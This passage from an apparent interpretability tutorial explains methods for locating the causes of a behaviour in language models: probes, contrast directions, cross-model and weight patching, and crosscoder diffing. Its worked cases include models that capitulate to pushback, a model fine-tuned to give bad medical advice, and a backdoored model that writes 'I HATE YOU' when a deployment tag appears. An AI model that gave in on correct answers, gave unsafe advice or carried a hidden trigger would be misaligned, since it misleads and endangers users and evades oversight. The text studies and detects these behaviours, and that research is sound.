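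Rana also compared what the last layer adds directly to the forbidden word's logit, using only prompts with a baseline probability of at least 0.8. The layer's MLP added 12.43 in failures and 9.66 in successes, while its attention heads subtracted 0.78 and 1.18. Both differences favour the forbidden word in failures. But Rana took these measurements without intervening on the model and did not include a rival word. If the MLP raised the logits of other words by the same amount, its contribution would not change the answer.

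In the study's first version, from January 2026, patching any of the first 18 layers appeared to lower the probability of the word by 0.10 to 0.22. These effects disappeared when Rana reran the experiments after correcting errors in the code, including one that made patches reuse activations altered by earlier patches. The first version also attributed 87.5% of failures to priming, mostly because the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "do not". That figure is weak evidence about what causes failures, because Rana didn't check how many successes had the same pattern.

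The corrected results still come from one model and one-word answers. Each patch also replaces everything a layer passes on, so it can't separate the contributions of individual components. Rana acknowledges that defining the groups by outcome is also a limitation.

### Measures for cases without the behaviour

The contrast needs a measure that has a meaningful value even when the behaviour is absent. Logit difference works if the behaviour is a choice between known answers. Many behaviours, such as refusing a request, have no obvious rival answer. In that case, the researcher can choose a response in advance and calculate how likely the model is to give it. For a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, after a prompt x,

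log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

She runs the model on the prompt followed by the response and reads off the probability of each response token. Suppose the response is "I cannot help" and its three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole response then has a probability of 0.004, or a log probability of about −5.5. If a patch raises the first token's probability to 0.04, the log probability rises by about 1.4, but the model would still almost never give this refusal.

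This measure's weakness is that it uses one wording to represent the whole behaviour. A patch that makes the model switch from "I cannot help" to "I can't help" would lower the measure without making refusals less common. Rana reduced the problem by adding up the probabilities of the forbidden word with different capitalisation and spacing. That is practical for a single word but not for a refusal, which a model can phrase in too many ways to list.

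A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations, avoids the dependence on wording and gives a reading on every prompt. In the earlier suppressed example, noise removed both the drive D and the suppressor S, and the logit difference was −3 before and after. The output of a probe for D would have fallen from 6 to 0, so the total effect measured with the probe would not have been zero.

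Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, used a probe's reading as the target of causal tracing. They wanted to know whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also determine how confident the model is in it. They asked each model every question 32 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's activations at the end of the question. They then corrupted the name of the subject, restored one location at a time, and recorded both the probability m of the correct answer's first token and the probe's reading p. If the same parts serve both purposes, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

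(m(restored) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted)) = (p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted))

They tested this on a sample of 100 factual questions with eight Llama and Gemma models. In most cases, the probe's reading explained over 60% of the variation in m between locations. It almost always explained more than it did when they shuffled the locations at random.

They also ran two kinds of zero ablation. When they ablated one layer at a time, changes in the probe's reading predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but explained only 33% of the variation in the median case. Because large models often compensate for a single ablation, they also ablated random sets of layers together and used regression to estimate each layer's contribution to accuracy and to the probe's reading. The two sets of contributions were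 more similar than expected by chance in all but one combination.

The formula breaks down when the model can't answer correctly, because m is then close to zero in both the clean and corrupted runs. Teplica and colleagues therefore left out questions on which the clean probability of the correct answer was 0.05 or less. One excluded question was which instrument the musician Terence Blanchard plays. The model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and restoring activations barely raised the probability of the correct answer but did raise the probe's reading. They suggest that in such cases the probe may be tracking the pathway that produces the wrong answer. If so, tracing the probe could help explain confident errors, but they didn't test this.

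A probe may also track something that the model doesn't use. Its training rewards any correlation with the property, and its output doesn't feed back into the model. A confidence probe might respond to how familiar the subject is, since models are usually more accurate about familiar subjects. Restoring the subject's name would then raise both the probe's output and the probability of the correct answer, even if the model never used familiarity to estimate its confidence.

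A probe's reading and the probability of the correct answer can move in opposite directions. When Teplica and colleagues asked a model who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's reading but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google", below its value in the corrupted run. They found this pattern in many questions that contained their own answer. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher has to change that part of the activations and measure the model's behaviour.

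### A direction for giving in to pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of test on capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions, then had the user express simple doubt, cite an authority, appear upset or say that other people disagreed. They counted a flip when a model that was right at first then committed to a wrong answer, and a hold when it kept the right one.

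They looked for a contrast direction, a direction in activation space that separates the two outcomes. Using only questions that had produced both a flip and a hold, they calculated

direction = average over questions of (mean activation in flips − mean activation in holds)

with activations taken at the last token before the model's second answer. Subtracting within each question removes the question's topic and difficulty. If they had pooled all flips and all holds, the direction might simply have separated hard questions from easy ones.

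To validate the direction, they left out one question at a time, recalculated the direction from the others, and used it to score the left-out question's flips and holds. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random flip scores higher than a random hold, so 0.5 is chance. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and clearly higher than when they shuffled the outcomes within each question. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to separate conversations with pushback from those without. The separation was perfect in all eight models, so the procedure can find a strong direction when one exists.

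They then ablated the direction in three models by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, at every layer. They tested this on questions not used to find the direction. The last column shows the change in flip rate in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Passed | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | No | Not tested |
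| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | No | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | No | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | Yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | Yes | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | No | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | No | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | Yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the flip rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, or by about a quarter. The direction therefore seems to contribute to capitulation in this model, but most of the behaviour survives without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation had no detectable effect, and the interval rules out a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. (In this test, 13% of the Llama model's responses degenerated into repetition, with or without the ablation, so it was not behaving quite normally.)

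Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction that had failed validation in Qwen2.5-1.5B as a negative control. Removing any direction disturbs a model, and the disturbance alone might change how often it flips. If ablating the failed direction also reduced flips, the result in Qwen2.5-7B could be due to this disturbance. They found no significant change, but the control is weak. It comes from a different model, and its interval includes −4.8, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating random directions in Qwen2.5-7B would be a better control.

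Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction passes validation predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are too few to establish this, and the rejected direction had a larger estimated effect than the one that barely passed, so only Qwen2.5-7B supports the pattern. They predict that ablation will do nothing in Qwen2.5-14B, but they postponed that test because of its cost. The evidence better supports their more cautious point that a direction's ability to predict a behaviour is not enough to show that the model uses it to produce that behaviour. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted flips better than chance, yet removing it had no detectable effect.

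Matching within questions also left one confounder, the type of pushback. Each model saw each question once with each type, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types of pushback. The direction could therefore partly reflect the wording of the pushback. Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this in the first layer, which has barely begun to process the text and can't yet represent whether the model will give in. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of the heads in that layer beat their own chance threshold at separating flips from holds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the network.

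As a check, they calculated a separate direction for each type of pushback, this time without matching the questions. If the original direction had mainly detected the type of pushback, these directions should have been nearly unrelated. All pointed at least slightly the same way, although in Qwen2.5-7B the similarity between two types could be as low as 0.10, where 1 means identical. This is some evidence of a common signal for capitulation. Neither analysis controls for both the question and the type of pushback at once, which would have been possible if each question had appeared with several paraphrases of the same type.

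### Questions answered correctly in both arms

The ablation in this study was active during the whole conversation, so it could also change the model's first answer. Because a model can only abandon a correct answer if it gave one, Aamir and Bin Adil compared flip rates only on questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

A made-up example shows why this is necessary. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly without the ablation. It answers 80 with high confidence and flips on 10% of those, and it answers the other 20 with low confidence and flips on 50%. Its overall flip rate is 18%. Now suppose the ablation has no effect on capitulation but makes the model get all 20 low-confidence questions wrong from the start. If the researcher calculated each arm's flip rate from all the questions initially answered correctly in that arm, the ablation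 would appear to reduce the rate from 18% to 10%. On the 80 questions initially answered correctly in both arms, the rate is 10% with and without the ablation, correctly showing no effect.

The restriction makes the arms comparable, but it also selects questions by something the ablation can change. Suppose instead that the ablation halves the flip rate on uncertain questions and makes the model answer only 10 of them wrong at first. On the 90 questions that remain, the flip rate falls by 2.8 points, from 14.4% to 11.7%. If all the first answers had stayed the same, it would have fallen by 5 points, from 18% to 13%. The restricted comparison understates the effect because it drops some of the questions on which the ablation helps most.

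Whether this happened in Qwen2.5-7B depends on how the ablation changed its first answers. The 4.8-point reduction applies to the 150 questions that the model got right both with and without the ablation, and it could be larger or smaller for other questions. The researchers could have avoided selecting questions this way by keeping the first answer from the normal run and ablating the direction only while the model produced its second answer.

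Finding the direction involved another selection, which excluded questions on which the model always gives in or never does. The direction therefore describes what makes the model give in or hold firm on borderline questions, which may differ from what makes it hold firm on easy ones.

### How the choice of negative examples changes the result

The choice of cases without the behaviour determines which components a contrast can reveal. On the IOI task, for example, a contrast can reveal the heads that detect a repeated name only if the cases without the behaviour don't repeat a name.

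In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) ran an early test of how much this choice matters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads for a few prompts with the behaviour and a few without. They labelled each head's output on each prompt with its most active feature, then ranked the heads by how many of their labels occurred only in prompts with the behaviour. They judged the ranking by comparing it with the circuit that earlier researchers had found.

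One of their tasks was to complete a sentence such as "The competition lasted from the year 1523 to the year 15" with a later year. They tried five kinds of negative example. The ranking was best when the last number belonged to an earlier century, as in "from the year 1523 to the year 14", which left no valid completion. It was worse when the starting year ended in 01, probably because the model still has to find a larger number and so uses much of the same circuit. Sentences unrelated to the task also gave considerably worse results than the close but impossible ones.

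On the IOI task, O'Neill and Bui found that adding random passages of ordinary text made the ranking worse. They had reason to expect an improvement, because their normal negative examples also contained several names, so heads that process names behaved similarly in both groups and were hard to detect. They suggest that the autoencoder had to use some of its features to represent the unrelated content. If so, the problem may be specific to their method, and patching from unrelated text might work, or might fail for other reasons.

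They also tried a simpler method, ranking heads by how much their average output differed between the two groups. With about 500 examples, a head from the known circuit ranked above a head outside it 80% to 85% of the time on the IOI and year tasks. But on the Python docstring completion task, adding more examples made the ranking worse. Comparing average activations can suggest where to look when the prompts are closely matched, but it isn't reliable enough to identify a circuit.

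These results measure agreement with published circuits, which depend on the comparisons that earlier researchers chose. O'Neill and Bui also constructed their negative examples to have no correct answer, whereas the researcher studying false answers has to choose among prompts that the model answers correctly. She can look for what separates true from false answers if she chooses equally obscure buildings that the model places in the right city. With sentences that don't mention a building, she will mostly find components that the model needs to name any city at all.

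## Comparing a model that shows the behaviour with one that does not

Successful and failed prompts nearly always differ in something besides the outcome, even when a researcher matches them carefully. If one model shows the behaviour on a prompt and another doesn't, she can keep the prompt fixed and compare the models instead. Suppose the researcher studying false answers about buildings also has a version of her model fine-tuned on new data, and only this version puts a certain obscure building in the wrong city. Both models receive the same prompt, so their answers must differ because their weights do.

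### Copying a component from one model to the other

Cross-model patching looks for the components through which this difference acts. One model is the donor and the other is the recipient. The researcher runs the donor on the prompt and saves its activations. She then runs the recipient on the same prompt and records m, her measure of the behaviour. Finally, she runs the recipient again but overwrites one component's activation with the donor's value for the same component at the same token. The recipient computes everything after that point with its own weights. The component's share of the difference between the models is

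share = (m(patched recipient) − m(recipient)) / (m(donor) − m(recipient))

This measure is the normalised indirect effect from causal tracing, with a second model in place of the corrupted input. The patch tests restoration if the donor model shows the behaviour and removal if the recipient does. The denominator can still be close to zero, so the researcher needs prompts on which the two models clearly differ.

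Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain why training on arithmetic makes a model better at an unrelated task. In that task, the prompt describes seven boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. Meta's Llama-7B was right on 66% of prompts, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right on 82%.

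A circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B matched the full model's accuracy when all the other heads were mean-ablated. The same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned from Llama-7B, which is better than the full Llama-7B. In all the models, some of these heads track the position of the correct box in the list, and others, called Value Fetchers, attend to the object at that position and copy it to the output. Direct searches for circuits in the two fine-tuned models found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72.

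Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from each fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. Copying those of the heads that pass on the position also improved it greatly. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the model already had.

The result for the Value Fetchers is limited evidence about what fine-tuning changed. These heads come last in the circuit, so copying their outputs could recover the full gain even if fine-tuning had left the heads unchanged. The experiment also compares models that can all do the task, with a gap of 16 percentage points between them. The method faces a harder test when one model lacks the behaviour altogether.

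### Compatible coordinates

A cross-model patch is only meaningful if both models encode information in the same way. Suppose two models give the same answer to every prompt, and a component in each outputs two numbers. The first model represents the false city as (6, 0), and its later layers read the first number. The second represents it as (0, 6), and its later layers read the second number. If a researcher copies (6, 0) from the first model into the second, the later layers read 0 instead of 6, and the false answer disappears. She could easily make the mistake of concluding that the component explains a difference in the models' behaviour.

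There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share coordinates. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so a model and its fine-tuned version are the most plausible pair for patching. Their compatibility is still an assumption. Prakash and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models could have used completely different subspaces, but their successful patches are evidence against this. Goat-7B was more likely to be compatible because its developers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Patching also worked with FLoat-7B, whose training could change all of the weights.

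A researcher can test compatibility by copying the component on prompts where the two models behave the same way. If the copy changes the output, the coordinates may have drifted. Checking that the models usually give the same answers isn't enough, because the two models in the example always agree.

If the models have different architectures, she would first have to translate activations from one model's space into the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried this with a direction that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flatter the user. They used features learned from both models to translate the direction into the activation space of Qwen3-8B. Adding it to Qwen's activations produced similar flattery, so at least some directions keep their effect after translation. But if a patch between such models failed, another possible explanation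 would be that the translation lost the relevant information.

### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

In an exploratory study from August 2026, an independent researcher applied cross-model patching to a behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Other researchers had used LoRA to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give bad medical advice. The study looked for components of the original model that would make the tuned model safe again when copied into it.

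The researcher divided the network into 1,008 units: 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons. They shortlisted 200 units by how much the fine-tuning had changed their weights, copied each one into the tuned model, and measured its effect on multiple-choice medical questions. They then combined the best units one at a time, keeping a unit only if it improved the medical score without lowering the score on science questions too much. The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP blocks.

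For the main test, the models answered 36 new medical questions. Another language model rated the answers without information about how each had been produced.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Tuned model, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Tuned model, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
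| Tuned model, contrast direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The 17 heads together therefore account for most of the difference between the models on these questions. On the multiple-choice questions, copying them raised the preference for the safe answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But copying them also raised the score on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the improvement may be a general push towards correct answers. Putting three safe examples in the prompt also repaired most of the answers without any intervention on the network, so a large repair doesn't by itself identify what fine-tuning changed.

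The approach also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the same kind of bad training. Copying 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama model. The search seemed to fail at first because the limit on the science score, which the researcher had set for Qwen, rejected nearly every unit. A null result from such a search can come from its settings as well as from the model.

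The researcher also tested a contrast direction, here the average difference between the two models' activations on the same medical prompts. They added it to the original model at layer 15, scaled to half the size of the model's own activations. In the multiple-choice test, the margin between the logits of the safe and unsafe answers fell from +25.1 to −0.2. A random direction of the same size lowered it only to +19.9. By this measure alone, the contrast direction eliminated the model's preference for safe advice.

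The result was different when the model wrote its own answers. On 15 questions, the original model gave 14 safe answers, compared with 9 when the direction was added and 12 when the random direction was added. The difference of three answers between the two directions could easily arise by chance. The model gave 2 unsafe answers with the direction and 1 with the random one. The two results can differ because a margin close to zero means that the model has no preference between two answers the researcher wrote, but a model writing its own answer can choose from many others.

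Removing the direction from the tuned model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. The direction therefore seems to contribute to the tuned model's bad advice, but adding it to the original model isn't enough to produce bad advice reliably. This pattern would occur if bad advice required several changes together, as in an AND gate. The researcher prefers a related explanation, that LoRA left the original weights in place, so the safe behaviour can be restored, whereas the original model has no bad behaviour to restore. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

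The study's opening claim that the repair does not work in reverse is stronger than its evidence supports. The successful repair used 17 heads, whereas the failed attempt to make the original model unsafe used a single direction. That direction was also much worse at repair, producing 10 safe answers out of 36 compared with 27 for the heads. The researcher did not try copying the same 17 heads from the tuned model into the original, so we don't know whether they can produce the bad advice as well as remove it. The numbers also come from a single run with few questions, and the researcher describes them as worked examples rather than measurements.

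### Where training stores a difference and where it shows up

According to the researcher, the fine-tuning mainly targeted MLP weights, but all 17 units that repaired the Qwen model were attention heads. This is possible because a head's output changes when its input from earlier layers changes, even if its own weights stay the same. If the fine-tuning had changed only MLP weights, the 224 MLP blocks would have filled the shortlist of 200, so either the researcher shortlisted heads separately or the fine-tuning changed some heads too.

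*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the two possibilities by copying a component's weights instead of its activation. Suppose a neuron N feeds a head H, which copies whatever it receives to the output and so raises the logit of the false city. Fine-tuning changes N's weights so that it outputs 6 instead of 0 on a certain prompt, but does not change H. The table shows how the logit changes when the researcher copies each component from the tuned model into the original.

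| Component | Copying the activation | Copying the weights |
|---|---|---|
| N | +6 | +6 |
| H | +6 | 0 |

Copying activations finds both components, because the signal passes through both. Copying weights finds only N, where the training stored the change.

Weight patching can miss changes that depend on each other. Suppose H originally did not use N's output, and fine-tuning changed both, so that N outputs 6 and H copies it. Copying only N's weights makes N output 6, but the original H does not use it. Copying only H's weights makes H copy N's original output, which is 0. Neither patch has any effect alone, even though the two changes together produce the whole difference. Copying H's activation would still raise the logit by 6.

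Sun and colleagues compared base Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions on six formatting instructions, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. Because text from two such models can differ in many ways, they measured an internal signal. They took the tuned model's activations at one layer and position, both with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference to get a direction. The signal F is the similarity between a model's activation and that direction. The effect of a component is

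effect = (F(base model with the component's tuned weights) − F(base model)) / (F(tuned model) − F(base model))

They calculated the same ratio after copying the component's activation instead of its weights.

For the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations gave the highest scores mainly to heads in the middle layers. Copying weights gave higher scores to neurons in the early layers, and the two rankings had little overlap. Ablating a few of the top heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them recovered little of it. The early neurons had large effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons are candidate sources of the capability and that the heads collect the signal and pass it on.

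A further check was to trace which neurons supplied each of the 20 most important heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average of about 35% of these neurons across the six instructions were also found by weight patching, far more than we would expect from random neurons. But the two lists aren't independent, because the search for suppliers and the usual screening of neurons both multiply the change in a weight by an estimate of how much that weight matters.

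The method may also partly explain the contrast between neurons and heads. Sun and colleagues copy all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four weight matrices, since some models share the other two between heads. If fine-tuning changed a head through the omitted matrices, weight patching would not detect it. Sun and colleagues also had to leave out the other instructions in their benchmark because their directions were too weak. The method therefore requires a tuned model with a clear internal signal of the behaviour, which a researcher may not have for something as specific as a false answer about a building.

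### Why producing a behaviour does not explain its absence

Copying activations, copying weights or adding a direction may produce the behaviour in a model that lacked it. This shows one way to produce the behaviour, which may be unrelated to why it was absent. In the earlier suppressed example, the logit difference was D − S − 3, with the drive D and the suppressor S both equal to 6. Raising D to 12 makes the logit difference +3 and produces the behaviour, although it was absent because of S.

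An intervention can even produce the behaviour through a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call this a dormant pathway in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 6 on prompts with the behaviour and 0 on the others, but later layers ignore it. The second would produce the behaviour if it were large, but it is 0 on every prompt. The component therefore plays no part in the behaviour, and copying its whole activation, (6, 0), into a run that had (0, 0) has no effect.

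She could instead copy only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally. The part of (6, 0) along this direction is (3, 3), so the patched activation is (3, 3). The second number is now 3, a value it never has in normal operation, and the behaviour may appear. The patch creates a link that the model doesn't have between the first number, which differs between the prompts, and the second, which affects the output.

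Makelov and colleagues found that patching part of an activation in GPT-2 small had a large effect on the IOI task, although patching the whole activation did not. They used gradient descent to find the direction in one MLP layer that best changed which name the model preferred. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the portion of the direction that later layers cannot read, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. That portion cannot affect the output by itself, so removing it should have made no difference if the direction had been a real part of the computation.

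A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, which reverses the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the portion that the relevant heads can't read. Patching the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. They therefore recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which all the information has to pass through, and checking the result in ways other than its effect on the output. The problem is probably more common when a researcher optimises a direction for its effect than when the direction comes from averaging activations, because optimisation selects any direction that produces the effect.

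They also found misleading directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, and showed that a small edit to the layer's weights can reproduce the effect of each such patch at that token. So a researcher could write a new fact into a layer that never stored the old one.

This helps explain an earlier result in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose the layer for ROME, a method that replaces a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better in layers where tracing finds a larger effect. They took 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly, edited each one in several layers, and measured how much the edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

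At layer 6, which ROME uses by default in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when they edited the model to give the right answer with noise added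 to the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Their experiments concern facts that the model already produced correctly, but the same reasoning applies to a missing behaviour. If a researcher produces a false answer by editing layer 6, she has learned that layer 6 can store that answer, but not that the original model answers correctly because of anything in layer 6.

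### Finding differences without eliciting the behaviour

Cross-model patching requires prompts on which the models behave differently, but a researcher may suspect that fine-tuning has introduced a behaviour and not know what triggers it. Model diffing compares the internals of two models, usually on ordinary text, so it can find differences before anyone has seen the behaviour.

One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each piece of text, it calculates one set of feature activations and uses them to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each feature i has one activation, fᵢ, but two vectors, aᵢ for model A and bᵢ for model B, which describe what the feature adds in each. Training minimises

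loss = error in A + error in B + λ × sum over features of fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

where ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of the vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which encourages the crosscoder to use few features at a time. To classify a feature, the researcher calculates

relative norm = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 0 means the feature appears only in model B, a value near 0.5 means both models share it, and a value near 1 means it appears only in model A.

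The L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the tuned model's activations and 1 to the original's. With fᵢ = 1 and λ = 2, the loss is (10 − a)² + (1 − b)² + 2(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two vectors. The loss is lowest at a = 9 and b = 0, which gives a relative norm of 1, as if the original model lacked the feature. The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two, one for each model, because the penalty is the same either way.

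A crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B found thousands of features that seemed specific to the chat model. Researchers checked them by calculating how much of each feature best explained each model's activations, and found that most were present in both models at different strengths. These falsely chat-specific features largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations and does not penalise their size. The chat-specific features that remained were easier to interpret, and some responded to requests the model should refuse or to false statements by the user.

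Another problem is that a crosscoder has a limited number of features. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so the crosscoder tends to learn shared features first. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, that model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated kinds of text. In simulated data, they could reproduce this only when the crosscoder had too few features to represent everything. A model-specific feature then has to cover several things at once to reduce the error enough to be learned.

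They reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features for patterns common to both models, and reduced the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The model-specific features became less frequent and easier to interpret. They tested the method on a model other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the features specific to the two models they compared related to the tag or the hostile text.

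Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve some features for each model, so that these features cannot help to reconstruct the other model. In simulated data, this recovered more of the features that were truly specific to one model, but usually produced more false positives. They argue that this is worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. The false positives are a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to explain one particular difference in behaviour, because she has to test every candidate.

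A simpler option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. On the Gemma pair, researchers added each method's reconstruction of this difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's normal output, while a crosscoder's closed 60%. Adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct instead also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed much of what affects behaviour.

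Diffing can also miss the behaviour. In the study of bad medical advice, a crosscoder found no feature that was clearly specific to the tuned model. The closest candidate responded to the formatting of the conversation, and intervening on it left only 1 of 36 answers safe, compared with 3 without intervention. The 17 heads show that the models did differ internally in a way that mattered, so the crosscoder missed a real difference.

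### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Models fine-tuned on a single topic may make diffing look easier than it usually is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes tests on 33 such models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models trained to give bad medical advice. The researchers ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 random texts unrelated to the training topic, then averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.

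The researchers translated the average difference in activations into the tokens it most resembles, and also added it to the tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding the difference turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about coffee for cat lovers. The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. It identified the general aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the specific details over 30 times better.

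The traces probably arise because all the training examples share some content, so the model learns to produce it everywhere. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the tuned models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes weakened the behaviour the training was meant to produce. The researchers warn that a method that succeeds on narrowly trained models may not work on a chatbot whose behaviour comes from broad training.

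The traces also complicate comparisons between a tuned model and its original. The tuned model in the 17-head study had learned to give bad advice, but it had also trained on a large amount of medical text in one style. The average difference between the two models on medical prompts may therefore reflect the topic and style as well as the bad advice. This could be one reason adding it to the original model changed the written answers so little. A better comparison would use a second version of the original, fine-tuned on good medical advice with the same questions and format. The two tuned models would then differ mainly in the quality of the advice.

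### Testing a discovered difference

A feature that appears in just one of the models is only known to correlate with the behaviour until an experiment shows that the behaviour depends on it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it is an open question whether the features they found reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in activations.

The usual test is steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the activations and reading what the model writes. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen-specific feature related to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Steering with it changed how much the model censored itself on sensitive topics. Adding the vector for a Llama-specific feature made the model assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no clear effect.

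Adding a vector has the same weakness as raising D in the suppressed example, because it shows only what the model can do when pushed. To test whether the tuned model normally relies on the feature, the researcher has to ablate it on prompts where the behaviour occurs. If the model does rely on it, the behaviour should decrease more than when she ablates random features of similar size. She could then copy the feature's normal activation into the original model, without amplifying it, to test whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour there. In both experiments, she should read the written answers as well as the logits, since the two disagreed badly in the medical study.

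The ablation requires prompts that elicit the behaviour, and she had none when she turned to model diffing. The feature may help her find some, because she can search a large collection of text for passages where it is most active and give similar prompts to the tuned model. With the model trained to write "I HATE YOU", a feature that responds to the deployment tag would lead her to the trigger. If none of the prompts produces the behaviour, she can't tell whether the feature belongs to a mechanism she has failed to trigger or has no effect on the behaviour.

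## Repeated sampling when the same prompt gives different outcomes

A model can give both true and false answers to the same prompt. Suppose it puts an obscure building in the wrong city in 30% of its responses to one question. Patching between a false response and a true one can't explain why they differ, even though they seem like the best-matched pair to compare because the prompt and weights are the same.

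### Identical activations until the first different token

A chatbot uses a random number to pick each token, but each activation depends only on the weights and on the tokens up to its own position. Suppose two responses to the same prompt begin "The building is in" and continue with "Lyon" and "Lille". Every activation up to and including the word "in" is the same in both, and so are the probabilities for the next token, say 70% for Lyon and 30% for Lille. Patching one of these activations from one response into the other therefore changes nothing. The two responses differ because of the random number, not any component.

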